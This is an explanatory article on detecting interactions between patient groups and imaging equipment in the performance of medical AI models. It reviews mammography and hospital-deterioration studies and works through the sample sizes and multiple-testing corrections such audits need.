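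Patient group and equipment can overlap without interacting. Suppose a program misses 10% of disease on fixed X-ray machines and 20% on portable ones, whatever the patient's race. If 30% of White patients and 50% of Black patients have portable X-rays, the program misses 13% of disease in White patients and 15% in Black patients. The gap arises entirely because Black patients have portable X-rays more often. An interaction would mean that moving to a portable machine raised the miss rate more for one group than for the other.

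Researchers can separate overlapping effects by including all the traits in one regression. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (Woo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that sorts small regions of mammograms into normal and possibly abnormal, using 13,390 regions from 5,404 patients. Before adjustment, most of the differences by age appeared highly significant. After adjustment, race and age made no significant difference, but false alarms were about 2.5 times as likely in the densest breasts as in the fattiest.

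Adjustment probably explains only part of this change. For the unadjusted comparisons, Woo and colleagues drew 200 resamples of their test data and treated each one as new evidence. With enough resamples, such a test makes even a trivial difference look significant. The adjusted results are more credible, but the regression has no terms for combinations of race, age and density. It therefore assumes that their effects add on the log-odds scale, and it cannot show whether dense tissue increases false alarms more in one racial group than in another.

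The data would have been sparse for that question anyway. Only 256 of the normal regions came from the densest breasts, and dividing them among three racial groups and four age groups would leave about 21 regions and three false alarms in each combination.

Two studies of programs that grade breast density included both race and image type. One of them, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* (Khara, Trivedi and colleagues, 2024), compared ordinary digital mammograms with synthetic ones, which a computer generates from a three-dimensional scan. A model trained only on digital images graded 80.5% of digital mammograms and 79.4% of synthetic ones correctly. A model trained on both types was right for 81.9% of Black women, 83.0% of White women and 82.2% of Asian women, although its training data included no Asian women. The results are encouraging for each factor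 separately, but the main results do not give accuracy by race within each image type.

In *Head-to-head comparisons of breast density assessment models using deep learning*, Anant, Hernández López and colleagues (2026) report the figures needed to calculate the interaction. They trained three types of network separately on digital and synthetic mammograms. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy between digital and synthetic images when telling dense from non-dense breasts. The interaction is the second change minus the first.

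| Network | Change for White women | Change for Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −2.6 | −1.8 | +0.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −2.5 | −1.9 | +0.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | −3.8 | −2.6 | +1.2 |

Each interaction has a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points, calculated from the published intervals. For ResNet-50, the interval runs from −2.0 to +3.6. The data are therefore compatible with no interaction and with one as large as the effect of image type itself. The true intervals are probably wider, because the published ones appear to treat several images of the same woman as independent.

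ResNet-50's loss on synthetic images differed by less than a point between White and Black women. The loss was significant for White women (p below 0.001) but not for Black women (p = 0.128). The study had fewer Black women, so the same loss was harder to detect in them. The difference in significance therefore doesn't show that the image type matters only for White women.

Anant and colleagues tested each network on the type of image it was trained on, and the digital and synthetic images came from different sets of exams. The results show how well networks can learn each format, but they give little information about the case that matters most to a hospital, in which a finished program is used on a format it was not trained on.

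### Searching for weak combinations

Instead of choosing two factors in advance, researchers can search a large data set for any combination of traits on which a model does badly. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, developed a method for this called AFISP. They tried it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 traits, including illnesses, age, sex and type of hospital. The method has four steps:

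1. For a range of sizes, find the part of the data, defined by the chosen traits, in which the model's expected error is highest. The AUC was 0.986 for all patients and 0.919 for the worst 5%.
2. Choose the largest such part in which performance falls below a set standard. The standard was an AUC of 0.944, and about 10% of the data fell below it.
3. Train a second, simpler model to describe the patients in that part with short rules, such as "sepsis and anaemia", using up to three traits per rule.
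4. Test the original model on everyone who fits each rule, and keep the rules for which it does significantly and substantially worse than the standard.

Thirteen groups remained, nine of which involved more than one trait. The lowest AUC was 0.81, in patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Retraining with more patients from that group largely closed the gap.

A model can perform poorly on a combination of conditions without an interaction between them. The AUC was 0.91 for patients with sepsis, 0.89 for those with acute respiratory failure and 0.83 for those with both. Adding the drops in AUC for the two conditions gives an expected value of about 0.81 for patients with both, close to the actual result. The comparison is rough because the first two groups include patients who had both conditions, but the model may do badly on these patients only because each illness separately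 makes prediction harder.

The more combinations a search examines, the more false positives it will produce. The 91 traits gave 34,716 possible groups defined by one or two traits. If the model did equally well in all of them, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about 1,700 false positives. An exhaustive search of these groups reported 748 in which the model did poorly. Many of the 748 overlapped, and they included all 13 that AFISP found.

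The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more tests. A simple correction for 34,716 tests lowers the required p-value from 0.05 to about 0.0000014, so the search needs about four times as many patients to have the same chance of detecting a real difference. AFISP avoids much of this increase by testing only a short list of rules.

Even so, some of its findings look less certain than reported. For patients with a nonspecific lung disease and no infection, the AUC had an interval of 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the standard of 0.944, yet the reported p-value was below 0.0001. The test used 100 resamples of the same patients and seems to have counted them as separate evidence, as in the mammography study. All the patients came from one hospital network, so nobody has confirmed the groups elsewhere.

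Searches can also miss real problems. When Subbaswamy and colleagues planted one weak group in artificial data, AFISP found it in about 83% of trials and the exhaustive search found it in about 95%. They acknowledge that neither method can find a weakness in a combination that is missing from the data.

More recent work derives the groups from the images. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* sorted 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 clusters, using the heart model's own output and features from a general image model. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded traits. Several clusters combined patient traits with image features, such as women with tubes or other support devices in view. The clusters differed more in the direction of the X-ray and other features of image acquisition than in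 demographics.

But the range exaggerates the effect of these conditions. Because the clustering used the model's output, it could group patients with low scores into one cluster, where sensitivity is bound to be low. Something unrecorded may also have mattered, since two clusters with support devices and otherwise similar descriptions had sensitivities of 39% and 15%, although the 39% figure is uncertain by 18 percentage points either way.

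*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) searches for patients on whom different clinical models disagree. Its results were clearest for patients with heart diagnoses as a whole and less certain for smaller combinations within that group. It recommends that such audits report their statistical power and how they corrected for multiple tests.

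### Why a study can miss an interaction

Suppose a study tests two patient groups on two scanners, with a quarter of its n sick patients in each of the four combinations. Write σ² for the variance of a single result, which is 1 for a detected case and 0 for a miss. The effect of the scanner, averaged over the patient groups, compares one half of the patients with the other:

variance of the scanner effect = σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n

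The interaction is the scanner's effect in one group minus its effect in the other. It uses four separate averages, each from a quarter of the patients:

variance of the interaction = 4 × σ²/(n/4) = 16σ²/n

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice as large, which is why detecting an interaction as large as the scanner effect requires the fourfold increase in sample size mentioned earlier. If the interaction is half that size, the required sample quadruples again, to 16 times the original.

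With sensitivities like those in the earlier worked example, a study needs about 1,600 sick patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a scanner effect of 5 points. It would need about 25,000 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of 2.5 points. With 1,600, the chance of detecting that interaction would be only 11%.

A non-significant result from that study would be very weak evidence against a 2.5-point interaction. The study would give such a result 95% of the time if there were no interaction and 89% of the time if there were a 2.5-point one. A hospital that had thought the two equally likely should therefore still put the chance of the interaction at about 48%.

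Real data are usually less balanced, so detecting an interaction takes even more patients. If one in ten sick patients belongs to the group of interest and, independently, one in ten is scanned on the new machine, only 1% meet both conditions. Detecting the 2.5-point interaction would then take about 190,000 sick patients.

Large interactions are much easier to detect. In a balanced study, about 400 sick patients are enough to detect an interaction of 20 points, roughly the size reported for pulse oximeters. Adequately balanced studies can therefore give useful evidence against a collapse in performance for a particular combination, even when they cannot rule out a moderate loss. To claim that an interaction is negligible, researchers must show that its whole confidence interval lies within a limit they chose beforehand. Khara and colleagues tested differences between racial groups this way,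 with a limit of 2 points, but did not apply the test to race and image type together.

### Data that could settle the question

Breast screening programmes may be the best source of data, because they examine many women and can later learn which cancers an AI program missed. The most useful hospitals would own two makes of machine and send each woman to whichever is free, so that both machines examine similar women. Researchers would run one finished AI program on all the mammograms with the same cut-off. They would also choose the pairs of conditions in advance, starting with pairs that have a known mechanism for interacting, such as dense tissue and a low X-ray dose.

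Each hospital would report the number of cancers found and missed for every combination of patient group and machine. Researchers could then measure the interaction within each hospital before averaging across hospitals. They could also see whether the interaction varies between hospitals, as the chest X-ray results suggest it might.

At the 1,600 cases per combination given earlier for a 5-point interaction, the study would need about 6,400 cancers. Woo and colleagues give up to five cancers per 1,000 women screened, so the study would need at least 1.28 million mammograms, more than three times the number of exams in the collection they used. If the estimated interaction were close to zero, its interval would extend about 3.5 points either way, which would support a 5-point limit for that program and that pair of conditions.
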